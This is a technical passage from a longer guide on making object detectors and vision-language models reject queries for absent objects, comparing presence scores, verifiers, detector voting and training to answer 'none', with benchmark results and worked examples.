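Choosing near misses involves a trade-off between false detections and mean AP. On street scenes, training on the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the detector's classes reduced the boxes on similar objects from 770 to 143, but lowered mean AP from 26.3 to 24.6. Training on the most distant candidate categories reduced the boxes to 226 and mean AP to 25.2. The closer categories are better for a robot if false detections are dangerous.

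The same method can repair a single known error. A street-scene detector often labelled horses as pedestrians. Training it on 100 images of horses reduced these errors on the remaining test images from over 1,000 to about 300. In a separate experiment, training on 64 horse images removed more than 60% of the false detections and training on 200 removed more than 80%, but adding more helped little. A developer who finds that a robot mistakes a particular kettle for a mug could photograph the kettle from many angles and train the detector on those images.

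The training data for an open-vocabulary detector has to label each combination of image and query, because the list of classes changes with every request. If the detector learned that horses are background, it would fail when someone asked for a horse. For example, a picture of a horse should get one box for "horse" and none for "pedestrian".

### Teaching a detector an "unknown" class

Other research trains a detector to put objects outside its vocabulary into a separate "unknown" class. Su, Huang and Chen (2026), in *OOVDet*, give the example of a street scene with the vocabulary "car", "traffic light" and "traffic sign". The detector should label other objects "unknown" instead of giving them the closest name on the list. In the retriever photograph, a detector with the vocabulary "tractor" should label the dog "unknown".

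OOVDet's method resembles an attention sink, except that it builds the extra class through training. It represents each known class as a cloud of text vectors and picks a vector from the sparse region at the edge of the clouds to stand for "unknown". During training, it treats the image regions it is most uncertain about as examples of unknown objects. A further loss pushes these examples away from the dense clusters of known objects.

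Su and colleagues built OOVDet from the detector RegionCLIP and tested it on two datasets, one with 5 unknown classes and one with 40.

| Test | Measure | RegionCLIP | OOVDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unknown classes | Unknown objects found | 45.1% | 56.4% |
| 5 unknown classes | Unknown objects given a known label | 2,567 | 2,142 |
| 40 unknown classes | Unknown objects found | 16.8% | 27.6% |
| 40 unknown classes | Unknown objects given a known label | 8,252 | 4,222 |

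OOVDet also became more accurate on the known classes, but thousands of wrong labels remain. The method is sensitive to its settings, and changing one smoothing parameter from 0.8 to 0.3 reduced the share of unknown objects it found from 56.4% to 0.3%. Training took 120,000 steps on four graphics cards.

OOVDet suits a robot with a fixed list of names better than one that takes free-form requests, because it builds the "unknown" class from the names on the list. Its tests also count wrongly labelled objects, whereas a robot's developer needs to know how often a query for one absent object returns nothing.

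### How SAM 3's presence score works

A detector usually has to decide from one region whether a mug is there and where it is. Recognising an object may require the whole scene, while drawing a box depends on local detail. SAM 3 separates the two tasks. Its last layers process 200 candidate vectors together with one extra learned vector, the presence token, from which the network estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image. The final score of box i is:

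score of box i = P(phrase is in the image) × P(box i matches, given that the phrase is in the image)

By default, SAM 3 keeps boxes that score at least 0.5. The numbers below are invented, and the first two rows are for the earlier examples of the kettle and the dimly lit mug.

| Image, for the query "red mug" | Box's own score | Presence score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, no mug | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
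| Red mug in dim light | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Red mug in good light | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Blue mug | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The kettle previously scored higher than the dimly lit red mug, but now any threshold between 0.06 and 0.45 separates them. The default threshold still discards the red mug, so a developer may need a lower one. The presence score is wrong for the blue mug, so no threshold can reject it and keep the dimly lit red one.

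At the default threshold, a presence score below 0.5 removes every box in the image, because it is multiplied by each box's own score, which can't exceed 1. The multiplication doesn't change the order of boxes within an image, so the presence score can't help choose between two mugs.

Carion and colleagues train the presence score on every image-phrase pair, but train the boxes' own scores only on images that contain the object. The network therefore never learns to lower the boxes' own scores when the object is absent. Software loses the protection against false detections if it reads only those scores, or if it sets the presence score to 1, which SAM 3 allows for tasks such as counting objects known to be present.

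### How much the presence score adds

Carion and colleagues found that adding the presence token raised IL_MCC from 0.77 to 0.82. The F1 score on present objects fell from 65.4 to 63.4, but the combined score rose from 50.7 to 52.2.

They also compared ways to train the presence score and the boxes' own scores. Training the boxes' scores to be low on images without the object, as most detectors of this type do, lowered the combined metric from 54.0 to 52.2. Training the product of the two scores directly raised it to 54.9. They preferred to train the scores separately, because the presence score can then be set to 1 when someone already knows the object is there.

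The hard negatives appear to matter much more than the presence token. They raised IL_MCC by 0.24 and the token raised it by 0.05, although the figures come from different training runs. A developer who adds a presence score to an existing detector but trains it on easy negatives will probably see only a small improvement.

The full SAM 3 has an IL_MCC of 0.82 on SA-Co/Gold, well above Grounding DINO and OWLv2 but below the human score of 0.94. It scores 0.90 on crowded scenes but only 0.76 on the part of the benchmark that concentrates on attributes, where people score 0.95, so it is weaker on requests like "the red mug". When Carion and colleagues replaced the presence score with the verdict of a VLM they had trained to check SAM 3's output, IL_MCC on the attribute phrases rose to 0.91.

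SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases with one or two attributes, so it can't judge "the mug next to the kettle" on its own. It also has difficulty with specialised categories, such as types of aircraft, unless a developer fine-tunes it. SAM 3 and the trained VLMs can generate labels for a new domain without human help. In a test on food and drink, training on these labels eventually worked almost as well as training on human-checked ones, provided the developers mixed in an equal amount of general data.

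### When the presence score rejects objects that are there

Other groups have found that the presence score can be too strict. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) ran SAM 3 on satellite and aerial images. In one test, they queried each image for 30 types of scene and chose the type with the highest presence score. This choice was right for 37.3% of the images, compared with 69.3% for CLIP, a model that matches whole images to text. SAM 3's presence score identified every parking lot but no churches, schools or viaducts.

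They then measured how much a perfect presence score would help on DIOR, a set of aerial images with 20 classes. Removing every box for an absent class raised SAM 3's mean AP only from 11.7 to 13.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The main problem was missed objects. The query "airport" had an AP of 0 with or without this filter, but 92 when SAM 3 also received a box around an airport in the same image. That comparison overstates the benefit of the box, because the result includes the object already marked.

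SAM 3 still did better on DIOR than OWLv2, whose best version reached 9.4, and far better than Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. Dabaja and Celik applied no confidence threshold to SAM 3, so their results don't give its rejection rate.

Ordinary photographs can also produce wrong rejections. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tested phrases that describe something other than a category. Every image contained what the phrase described. When prompted with "camouflaged object", SAM 3 returned an object on only 2% of the images in COD10K, a dataset of camouflaged animals. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the average overlap between SAM 3's outlines and the correct ones rose from 0.01 to 0.47, so the network had located many of the animals and the presence score had suppressed them.

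The wording of a query can be enough to make a detector miss an object that is present. On a dataset of transparent objects, SAM 3 returned something for "glass" on 93% of the images and for "see-through object" on 1%. Wu and colleagues compared 18 pairs of a noun and a descriptive phrase, and SAM 3 accepted the noun more often in every pair. A robot's software should therefore change "the see-through thing" to "glass" before it calls SAM 3. If the software tries several wordings and accepts a box from any of them, the developer has to measure false detections for the whole set, because each wording adds another chance of a false detection.

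The newer SAM 3.1 has not changed this, as its acceptance rates in the same study are almost identical to SAM 3's. The opposite error persists too. Wu and colleagues cite CAFE, a test with edited images, in which SAM 3 often outlined an object accurately despite a misleading prompt.

Their own model, UNVEIL, keeps a presence score but trains it differently. UNVEIL learns from images that people or dataset labels have confirmed to lack the named object, and each phrase gets its own threshold, chosen to balance recall against rejection. The training also prevents the presence loss from altering the features that locate objects. Without that separation, results were worse on 8 of 15 test sets. The same separation could protect another detector's ability to find objects when a presence score is added.

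### Choosing by access, data and speed

| Change | Access needed | Data needed | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | The detector's word embeddings | About 64 labelled images to choose the sinks | 8 to 24 extra sinks in each prompt |
| Fine-tuning a fixed-class detector | Its weights and some original training data | About 2,000 near-miss images, or 100 to 200 for one known error | None |
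| Training an open-vocabulary detector on hard negatives | Its weights and some original training data | Checked absent queries, ideally several per image | None |
| Switching to SAM 3 | SAM 3's public weights | Labelled queries to choose a threshold | 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre graphics card |

Sinks are the obvious first step for someone who already uses LLMDet or MM-Grounding DINO, because they take a few lines of code and are easy to remove. Developers can't access the embeddings of a detector that is available only through an API, but they could try adding the string "[()]" to the prompt as an extra class, since it is ordinary text. Ruis and colleagues report no such test on the API-only models, and it would work only if the API accepts the string and returns the label of each box.

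Fine-tuning doesn't require the whole original dataset. On street scenes, Wu and colleagues got similar results from the 2,000 original images on which YOLO had made the most errors. Fine-tuning makes most sense when the detector runs on a small onboard computer and looks for a short, stable list of objects.

For open-ended requests in the form of short noun phrases, SAM 3 has the strongest results on absent queries among the detectors compared here. It has about 850 million parameters and will run more slowly on a robot's own hardware than on an H200. A robot that can't run it on every frame could instead use it to check a faster detector's boxes.

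## Adding a separate check on the proposed box

A verifier is a second step that accepts or rejects what the detector proposed. It doesn't need the detector's weights, so it also works with a detector available only through an API. If the detector boxes a kettle for the query "red mug", a VLM given the same photograph can answer that there is no red mug, and a robot using the system won't reach for the kettle. How much the verifier helps depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the detector.

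### The arithmetic of two steps

At its low threshold, the invented detector used earlier to compare thresholds has 90% recall and returns a box for 60% of absent queries. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of its right boxes and 10% of its false ones. A box now has to pass both steps, so the rates multiply:

recall = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

absent queries that still get a box = 0.60 × 0.10 = 6%

The 10% acceptance rate has to hold for the false boxes that this detector proposes, and many of those may be on objects that would fool any model. Suppose the verifier always accepts a third of the false boxes and accepts 10% of the rest. It then accepts 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 40% of the false boxes, so 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% of absent queries still get a box. Adding verifiers with the same weakness could not bring this below 0.60 × 1/3 = 20%.

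| System | Recall | Absent queries with a box | Share of boxes that are wrong, if half the queries are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no check | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| High threshold, no check | 70% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Low threshold, check with separate errors | 85.5% | 6% | 6.6% |
| Low threshold, check with shared errors | 85.5% | 24% | 21.9% |

A verifier can only remove boxes, so it can't recover an object that the detector missed. The detector's threshold should therefore be lower with a verifier than without one.

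Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the same two quantities as the threshold: the share a of queries for absent objects, and how many times as bad a wrong action is as a missed object, c. With separate errors, the check loses 0.045(1 − a) right boxes per query and prevents 0.54a wrong ones, so it is worthwhile when c > 0.083(1 − a)/a. If a tenth of the queries are for absent objects, the check is worthwhile when a wrong action is more than 0.75 times as bad as a missed object. With shared errors, it must be more than 1.1 times as bad.

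These calculations assume one box per query. If the detector proposes three false boxes and the verifier independently has a 10% chance of accepting each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. To measure the real rate, a developer can run the detector on the absent queries set aside for tuning, then run the verifier on every false box.

Ma and colleagues tested a check on Grounding DINO, using RefCOCOg phrases of which 30% had been moved to other pictures. With the best confidence threshold, the detector had 73.4% recall and a rejection rate of 44.6%. When a small trained verifier decided whether to accept the proposed box instead, recall was 77.5% and the rejection rate was 96.2%. The gain should be smaller for phrases that nearly match something in the picture.

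### Comparing the crop with the text

The image-text model CLIP can serve as a fast verifier:

1. Cut the box out of the photograph, with a small margin.
2. Turn the crop into a vector with CLIP's image encoder, and the query into a vector with its text encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
4. Do the same for some alternatives, such as "a blue mug", "a kettle" and "a bowl".
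5. Accept the box only if the query beats the alternatives by a margin chosen on tuning data.

The alternatives matter because a similarity score means little on its own. Suppose a crop of a kettle scores 0.24 for the query "a red mug" and 0.29 for "a kettle". CLIP typically multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so "a red mug" gets a probability of exp(24) ÷ (exp(24) + exp(29)) = 0.7%. Without "a kettle" on the list, "a red mug" might win, as "tractor" did when it was the only word in the prompt.

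A crop also removes the surroundings. CLIP can't verify "the mug next to the kettle" if the kettle is outside the crop, and a distant mug may cover too few pixels to recognise. Similarity scores are also not very reliable for choosing boxes. *Connecting the Dots* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists an average accuracy of 48.4% on the RefCOCO datasets for ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to choose among candidate boxes, and 65.1% for the paper's own system, which has language models compare descriptions.

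Another result suggests that match scores are also weak evidence of absence. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to match CLIP's text vectors to Grounding DINO's region features, and used the match score to answer POPE's yes-or-no questions. These answers were right only 56 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network didn't use crops, so this evidence is indirect. A CLIP check makes most sense as a fast filter for obvious errors, such as a dog labelled "tractor", with a stronger check after it.

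### Asking a VLM whether the object is there

A VLM can look at the whole photograph, so it can use the surroundings. Ma and colleagues ask whether the phrase is "in the image" and request a yes or no. The software can use the answer as it stands, or compute a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

s = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The plain answer corresponds roughly to a threshold of 0, but the threshold with the highest joint accuracy on RefCOCOg's validation set was −3.58. At that threshold, the check accepts a box even when "no" is up to about 36 times as probable as "yes" (exp(3.58) ≈ 36), so the plain answer was evidently much too strict for these phrases.

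The table shows results on the RefCOCOg test set. As before, 30% of the queries are for objects absent from the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated the boxes, and the software moved each one to the nearest box from Grounding DINO. The trained head is a small network, explained later in this section.

| Check | Recall | Rejection rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always answer | 86.6% | 0% | 0.606 |
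| Plain yes or no | 78.2% | 97.8% | 0.841 |
| Tuned yes-or-no score | 85.4% | 92.9% | 0.877 |
| Trained head | 85.6% | 96.3% | 0.888 |
| Plain yes or no, and trained head | 77.9% | 98.7% | 0.841 |

Combining the last two checks adds less than a point to the better rejection rate, because they mostly reject the same queries.

Using the plain answer lowers recall by about 8 points, which matters when few queries name absent objects. Ma and colleagues recalculated joint accuracy for a test in which only 5% of queries do. It was 0.823 when the system always answered, 0.792 with the plain answer and 0.858 with the tuned score. A developer who can read the VLM's probabilities would therefore do better to tune the threshold. With an API that returns only text, the plain answer is the only choice, and it can be less accurate than always answering if people rarely ask for absent objects.

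Near matches are harder to reject here too. For a quarter of the moved phrases in the validation set, the new picture contained an object of the same category as the one described. The plain answer rejected 90.8% of these near matches and 99.1% of the other moved phrases. A tuned threshold on Grounding DINO's own score rejected only 19.3% of the near matches.

Asking a question about the whole image can't show whether the box is on the wrong object. Suppose a robot is told to fetch the red mug from a counter that also holds a blue one, and the detector boxes the blue mug. "Yes" is the correct answer to "Is there a red mug in the image?", but the robot still fetches the wrong mug.

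### Why a separate question beats waiting for a refusal

A VLM that outputs boxes could in principle handle both detection and verification by returning no box when the object is absent. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with asking a separate question. They tested 729 RefCOCOg phrases, each in its original form and with one attribute changed so that it described nothing in the picture. The prompt for a box explicitly allowed an empty answer.

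| VLM and method | Recall | Rejection rate | Pairs with both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, empty answer allowed | 84.4% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separate question | 77.1% | 87.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, empty answer allowed | 88.1% | 14.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, separate question | 80.5% | 91.2% | 72.7% |

Asking the separate question raises the rejection rate at least sixfold but lowers recall by 7 to 8 points. The model, picture and phrase are the same, so the difference must come from the task.

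The likely reason is that the VLM has information about absence but doesn't use it when asked for a box, perhaps because nearly all such requests in its training were answered with one. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-VL's internal state just before it begins to answer. Given a random present query and a random moved phrase, the classifier scores the present one higher 99.4% of the time.

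Guo and colleagues found a similar gap with questions such as "What color is the dog?" about pictures without a dog. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL-30B avoided inventing an answer for only 37.2% of the absent objects. When the prompt also told the model to verify that the object was there, this rose to 83.2%. A vaguer instruction to inspect the image carefully helped less, so the prompt should name the object. These questions had text answers, but the results suggest the same cause.

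A separate question is much less effective for long descriptions. On GroundingME's 201 absent queries, Qwen2.5-VL rejected 22.4% and Qwen3-VL rejected 16.9% when the plain answer was used. The check also cut Qwen2.5-VL's recall from 24.3% to 11.1%, which lowered joint accuracy over the whole benchmark. A developer could split a long description into short claims and ask about each, but a VLM that confirms each true claim 98% of the time will confirm all ten out of ten true claims only about 82% of the time.

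Joint accuracy can also hide the benefit of a separate check when most queries are for present objects. RefBench-PRO, a benchmark of reasoning queries, has 5,000 for present objects and 1,000 for absent ones. On this benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL has a joint accuracy of 0.560 if the software abstains only when the model writes no box, and 0.524 with the separate question. Yet the separate question raises the share of absent queries rejected from 5.2% to 56.5%. If half of the queries were for absent objects, joint accuracy would be about 0.54 with the separate question and 0.36 without it.

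### Asking about each candidate, with "none" allowed

To catch a box on the wrong object, the verifier has to examine the boxes themselves. The usual method gives a VLM several candidate boxes from the detector and lets it pick one or answer "none". Ma and colleagues mention three earlier systems of this kind. Candidate-region selection (CRS) trains a VLM to make this choice among a detector's top candidates. ROD-MLLM also rejects absent targets, and Rex-Thinker reasons in text about each candidate and can reject them all.

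Luo and colleagues build their system, GroundingAgent, entirely from existing models. It works as follows:

1. A VLM describes the whole image.
2. A language model reads the query and this description, and lists objects to look for.
3. A detector proposes boxes for each name on the list.
4. The software merges overlapping boxes, drops any that cover less than 2.5% of the image, and keeps at most ten.
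5. The VLM describes the content of each remaining box.
6. The language model compares each description with the query, writes out its reasoning, and marks the box as a match or not.

On the RefCOCO datasets, the language model has to mark exactly one box because every query has one referent. A system that can abstain has to let the model mark none. The size limit also needs changing for a robot. In a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, the limit removes any square box less than about 274 pixels wide, which would include the box around a mug on the far side of a kitchen.

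The language model doesn't receive the image in step 6, so it can't correct a wrong description. If the VLM describes a burgundy mug as "a dark mug", the language model may reject it for the query "red mug". When Luo and colleagues replaced the VLM's descriptions with the original query text, the selection step was correct about 90% of the time, which suggests that poor descriptions cause many of the system's errors.

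Ma and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL the candidates directly and compared three formats. For each RefCOCOg phrase, a small matching network picked the top five candidates, which included a correct box for 97.3% of the objects that were present. The last row of the table shows the same VLM after one round of training on about 24,000 examples, 30% of which had the answer "none".

| Format | Right box, present queries | "None", absent queries | Joint accuracy |
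|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered boxes drawn on the picture | 58.7% | 74.3% | 0.632 |
| List of box coordinates | 76.0% | 79.1% | 0.767 |
| One box at a time, true or false | 69.2% | 95.3% | 0.770 |
| List of box coordinates, after training | 87.8% | about 96% | 0.899 |

Without training, letting the VLM write its own box and then asking whether the object is there works better than any of the formats for offering it candidate boxes. Of these formats, drawing numbered boxes works worst. With the coordinate list, offering ten candidates instead of five lowered the share of correct boxes from 76.0% to 69.5%, even though the candidates included a correct box more often.

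The true-or-false format, which judges one box at a time, has the best rejection rate of the untrained formats, but the VLM also rejects all five boxes for 9.3% of the present objects. With the other two formats, it wrongly answers "none" for at most 1.4%. The true-or-false format could still be a reasonable choice for a robot that might pick up something dangerous, despite its lower recall.

After two to three hours of training on one graphics card, the coordinate list is the best of these methods on moved phrases, but not on other absent queries. On one of gRefCOCO's test sets, the trained selector got 44.7% of the queries exactly right, compared with 51.9% for the VLM's own boxes with a plain yes-or-no question. The selector also returned "none" for 19% of the present objects in a small set of reasoning queries.

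### Letting several detectors vote

Detectors can check each other if they make different mistakes. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWLv2 to correct image captions. The method treats boxes as the same object if their intersection over union is at least 0.7, and adds an object to the caption if the combined confidence of the three detectors is at least 0.5. It removes an object from the caption only if none of the three finds it.

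The removal rule protects correct captions, but it would work poorly for a robot. The table shows how often a set of three detectors would accept an absent object if each alone returned a box for 60% or for 20% of absent queries. It assumes that each detector has 90% recall and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an object | Recall | Absent accepted, 60% each | Absent accepted, 20% each |
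|---|---|---|---|
| At least one detector finds it | 99.9% | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| At least two find it | 97.2% | 64.8% | 10.4% |
| All three find it | 72.9% | 21.6% | 0.8% |

A majority vote makes false detections more frequent if each detector is wrong more than half the time. The developer therefore has to raise each detector's threshold before taking the vote.

Requiring the boxes to overlap helps when the detectors give different objects the same wrong label. It helps less on a bare counter, where the kettle may be the only object to box. Grounding DINO and LLMDet share a design and probably make many of the same errors, so pairing one of them with a late-interaction detector such as OWLv2 should give more independent votes.

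Checking whether two methods agree can also reveal boxes on the wrong object. Ma and colleagues compared boxes generated by Qwen2.5-VL with boxes that their matching network selected from Grounding DINO's candidates. On RefCOCOg's validation set, where every object was present, the two agreed on 78.5% of the queries, and 93.6% of those boxes were right, compared with 86.7% for Qwen2.5-VL alone. On Ref-L4, which has longer phrases and less common objects, they agreed on only 47.4% of the queries, but 92.5% of those boxes were right, compared with 83.3% for Qwen2.5-VL alone. The two methods were not independent, because the network used Qwen2.5-VL's internal state. A more independent pair might catch more errors.

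### A small trained head

A developer with access to a model's internal vectors can train a small network, or head, to accept or reject boxes. Ma (2027), in *HKVLM*, a paper released in June 2026 for a conference the following year, combines such a head with two models that stay unchanged:

1. Grounding DINO proposes 300 boxes, each with a feature vector.
2. Qwen2.5-VL reads the picture and the query and produces one vector.
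3. Two small networks map both kinds of vector into a shared space, and the software picks the box whose vector best matches the query's.
4. The verification head reads the query's vector and the chosen box's vector, and estimates the probability that the query has a referent.
5. The system returns the box only if both this probability and the match score pass their thresholds.

Ma trained the head on phrases that describe an object in the image, names of categories missing from the image, and phrases that match no object because of a small edit to a relation. The table shows how the check changed results on POPE, where returning a box counts as answering "yes".

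| POPE version | Absent objects accepted, without and with the check | Accuracy, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 58.7% → 13.5% | 60.8% → 87.4% |
| Common objects | 66.7% → 28.5% | 56.8% → 79.9% |
| Objects that often appear together | 67.1% → 42.2% | 56.6% → 73.1% |

The check lowered accuracy on present objects by 2 to 5 points. Its performance also depended on its training examples. The head did worse on the hardest version of POPE when randomly moved phrases were the only absent queries in training. When training included no absent queries, the system accepted at least 69% of absent objects.

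These results are optimistic because Ma chose the thresholds for POPE. Ma and colleagues tested a later version of the system with thresholds set on RefCOCOg. On POPE's hardest version, it accepted 2.8% of the absent objects but found only 21.6% of the present ones. Its accuracy was 59.4%, close to guessing.

Only 41 to 49% of the boxes the original system returned for present objects were on the intended object, so passing the check didn't guarantee that the box was right. A check also can't verify attributes that the picture doesn't show, and on prompts about sensitive attributes of this kind, the system still made unsupported detections 57.6% of the time.

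### What the trained head really measures

In November 2026, Ma and colleagues published a controlled study of this design. They attached the head, without retraining, to boxes generated by Qwen2.5-VL and compared it with the VLM's own yes-or-no answers. The head did slightly better than those answers on moved phrases, but always did worse on public benchmarks with other kinds of absent query. All thresholds in the table come from the moved phrases.

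| Test | Measure | Plain yes or no | Tuned score | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random objects | Accuracy | 88.3% | 93.2% | 69.7% |
| POPE, hardest version | Accuracy | 86.4% | 85.9% | 68.6% |
| Edited RefCOCOg phrases | Rejection rate | 87.0% | 56.5% | 38.0% |
| gRefCOCO, second test set | Queries exactly right | 51.9% | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| RefBench-PRO | Rejection rate | 56.5% | 20.9% | 27.1% |

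The head's training labels explain part of this. A training example counts as positive whenever the referent is in the picture, even if the chosen box is on something else. The head therefore learns to predict whether the referent is present, but gets no training signal about whether the box is correct.

Ma and colleagues retrained the head with one input at a time to see which it relies on. They measured how often it scored a random present query above a random moved one. It did so 99.4% of the time with all its inputs, 99.5% with only the VLM's query vector, and 93.1% with only the box's features. The box adds nothing once the query vector is available, so the head is in effect another way to read the VLM's own estimate of whether the object is present.

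This also explains why the head fails on edited phrases. In the moved phrases it was trained on, the whole description usually comes from another scene. Changing "red mug" to "blue mug" makes only the color wrong, and the head's training included few queries with a single wrong attribute. The VLM's yes-or-no answer draws on much broader training.

Harder training examples made the head stricter but not much better at separating present from absent objects. When Ma and colleagues added absent queries from gRefCOCO's training set, the rejection rate on its second test set rose from 64.6% to 82.1%, but the share of present queries that the head let through fell from 89.3% to 72.8%. The share of queries answered exactly right hardly changed.

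A more promising change is to label an example as positive only if the chosen box is correct. On POPE's hardest version, this raised accuracy from 76.3% to 82.0% for boxes chosen by the matching network. On RefCOCOg, joint accuracy stayed about the same, but the head's scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. This label also suits a robot, whose software must determine whether the chosen box is correct before moving the arm.

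Given these results, a plain or tuned yes-or-no question is the better default. A trained head is worth considering if the developer can collect absent queries that closely resemble those the robot will get.

### Pictures that fool the verifier

VLMs sometimes report an absent object in pictures that look nothing like it. Google's PaliGemma answers "yes" when asked whether pictures of colourful Wellington boots contain an apple, or whether pictures of baobab trees contain a sausage. Some errors follow an association, such as reporting a bathtub in pictures of bath bombs, or a ptarmigan (a bird that has several peaks named after it) in pictures of mountain scenery. Such errors are more common for objects that rarely appear in image datasets.

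The verifier makes the same mistake on many similar pictures, so knowing that it accepts 10% of false boxes on average can mislead a robot's developer. It might accept none in nine kitchens and nearly all of them in the tenth, because of one unusual kettle. Checking another photograph of that kettle would probably give the same wrong answer.

Standard tests can miss such clusters because their pictures are too ordinary. Even the COCO pictures most similar to the misleading ones often don't cause the error. POPE also has too many labelling mistakes to measure the errors that remain. According to its labels, PaliGemma wrongly affirms 137 of 4,500 absent objects, but 35 of those 137 are actually in the picture and another 31 are ambiguous.

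A developer can search for the clusters directly:

1. For each object the robot may have to fetch, ask a language model for scenes and things that often go with it, but don't contain it.
2. Collect pictures of these, preferably from places like those where the robot will work.
3. Ask the verifier whether the object is there, and keep the pictures that get a "yes".
4. Have a person remove the pictures that do contain the object.
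5. Search for more pictures that resemble the remaining ones, and repeat.

Running OWLv2 on the pictures and discarding any with a score above 0.1 can save work in step 4. However, in a sample of pictures that passed this filter, 5.2% still contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

Pictures found with this filter are also cases where OWLv2 and the VLM disagree. They would cause no false detections in a system that runs OWLv2 at a threshold of 0.1 or higher and uses the VLM only to check its boxes, because OWLv2 would propose no box to check. They are more likely to cause them in a system that relies on the VLM alone, or whose detector proposes a box for almost any query.

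Verifiers also reject objects that are present, especially when the query contains a negation. Ma and colleagues report how many phrases pass each check on Ref-Adv-s, a set of difficult phrases that all have a referent. Qwen2.5-VL's plain answer accepted 69.1% of the ordinary phrases but only 50.3% of those with a negation, such as "the person not wearing a tie". The tuned score accepted 93.2% of the negated phrases. If a robot's users often use negations in their requests, the tuning data should include them.

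### Speed and the order of the checks

If a box has to pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't affect the final verdict, but it does affect the average time. Let check A take time t_A and reject a share r_A of the boxes, and likewise for B. If the two reject boxes independently, running A first takes t_A + (1 − r_A)t_B on average, so A should go first when

t_A ÷ r_A < t_B ÷ r_B

Suppose a CLIP comparison takes 10 milliseconds and rejects 30% of the boxes, while a question to a VLM takes 400 milliseconds and rejects 45%. Running CLIP first takes 10 + 0.7 × 400 = 290 milliseconds on average. The reverse order takes 400 + 0.55 × 10 = 405.5 milliseconds.

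A VLM can answer a yes-or-no question relatively quickly because it has to produce only one word, whereas a box takes many symbols. When the VLM also writes the boxes, it makes sense to ask first whether the object is present and request a box only after a "yes". Checking each candidate separately takes much longer. With ten candidates, GroundingAgent's procedure can need 22 calls to a VLM or language model, plus the detector's work.

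A grounding system can save time by having the VLM read the query once and a small network choose among a detector's boxes, instead of having the VLM write a box. Ma and colleagues found that this took 41% as long per request, or 23% when about four requests for the same picture shared one detector pass. The trained head itself adds little time, but attaching it to a VLM that writes its own boxes requires an extra detector pass, because the head needs the detector's features.

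Another way to save time is to skip the slow check when the object is probably present. Guo and colleagues do this with VLMs that have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer sends every token to a few of its many sub-networks. Before the model starts to answer, a simple classifier uses the routing decisions for the object's name to predict whether the object is absent. If it predicts absence, the software repeats the question with an instruction to verify that the object is present. A classifier that used the last layer's internal vectors instead was almost as accurate (98.2% against 98.5%), so the method should also work with other VLMs that have public weights.

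| Qwen3-VL-30B, first dataset | Absent objects, right answers | Present objects, right answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 37.2% | 96.3% | 66.8% |
| Check every time | 83.2% | 89.3% | 86.3% |
| Check when absence is suspected | 82.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% |

Checking selectively avoided about half of the extra calls and was more accurate than always checking, because the instruction to verify sometimes makes the VLM reject objects that are present. On a second dataset, with the same threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged the object as possibly absent in 79 of the 115 pictures that contained it, and the system avoided only 16% of the calls. The threshold for skipping a check therefore needs recalibrating for each new setting, as the detector's threshold does.

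## Training a vision-language model to answer "none"

Training can teach a VLM to answer "none" when an object is absent, so that a single call returns either a box or a refusal. A separate check instead leaves the VLM unchanged and catches its false boxes afterwards. The main risk of training is over-refusal, in which the model also answers "none" for objects that are in the picture.

### How rarely models refuse without it

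GroundingME, the benchmark of long descriptions from December 2025, shows that vision-language models rarely reject absent objects when extended reasoning is switched off. Its 201 absent queries get an object's appearance, parts, text or state wrong. Li and colleagues tested 25 models in this setting, and 16 rejected none of these queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate, at 7.0%, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 6.0%.

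Being good at finding objects did not make models better at rejecting absent ones. Qwen3-VL-235B had the best overall score, 45.1%, but rejected nothing, while Llama-Nemotron-8B scored 10.4% overall and rejected 5.5%. When Ma and colleagues reran the test on Qwen3-VL-8B, it also rejected nothing.

Model size may matter more for queries that require knowledge of particular people, places or brands. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) reports that larger Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models reject absent queries more reliably than smaller ones. Its queries include landmarks, celebrities and logos, which a larger model is more likely to know. GroundingME's queries require little such knowledge, but the model has to compare every detail with the picture.

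### What reasoning adds

Many recent VLMs can write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues switched this on for seven models: GLM-4.5V, MiMo-VL-7B, Seed-1.6-Vision and four sizes of Qwen3-VL. All seven then rejected some queries for absent objects, but the rates were low, from 1.5% for Seed-1.6-Vision to 9.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

The same model can reason well or badly about the same query. For the child in the white shirt, one answer from Qwen3-VL-235B excused the mismatch and the other did not. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write 16 answers to each query. A judge model compared the answers in pairs and kept the better-reasoned one each time, until one was left.

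| How the answer was chosen | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the 16 answers | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B as judge, without the reasoning | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge, with the reasoning but not the picture | 15.4% |
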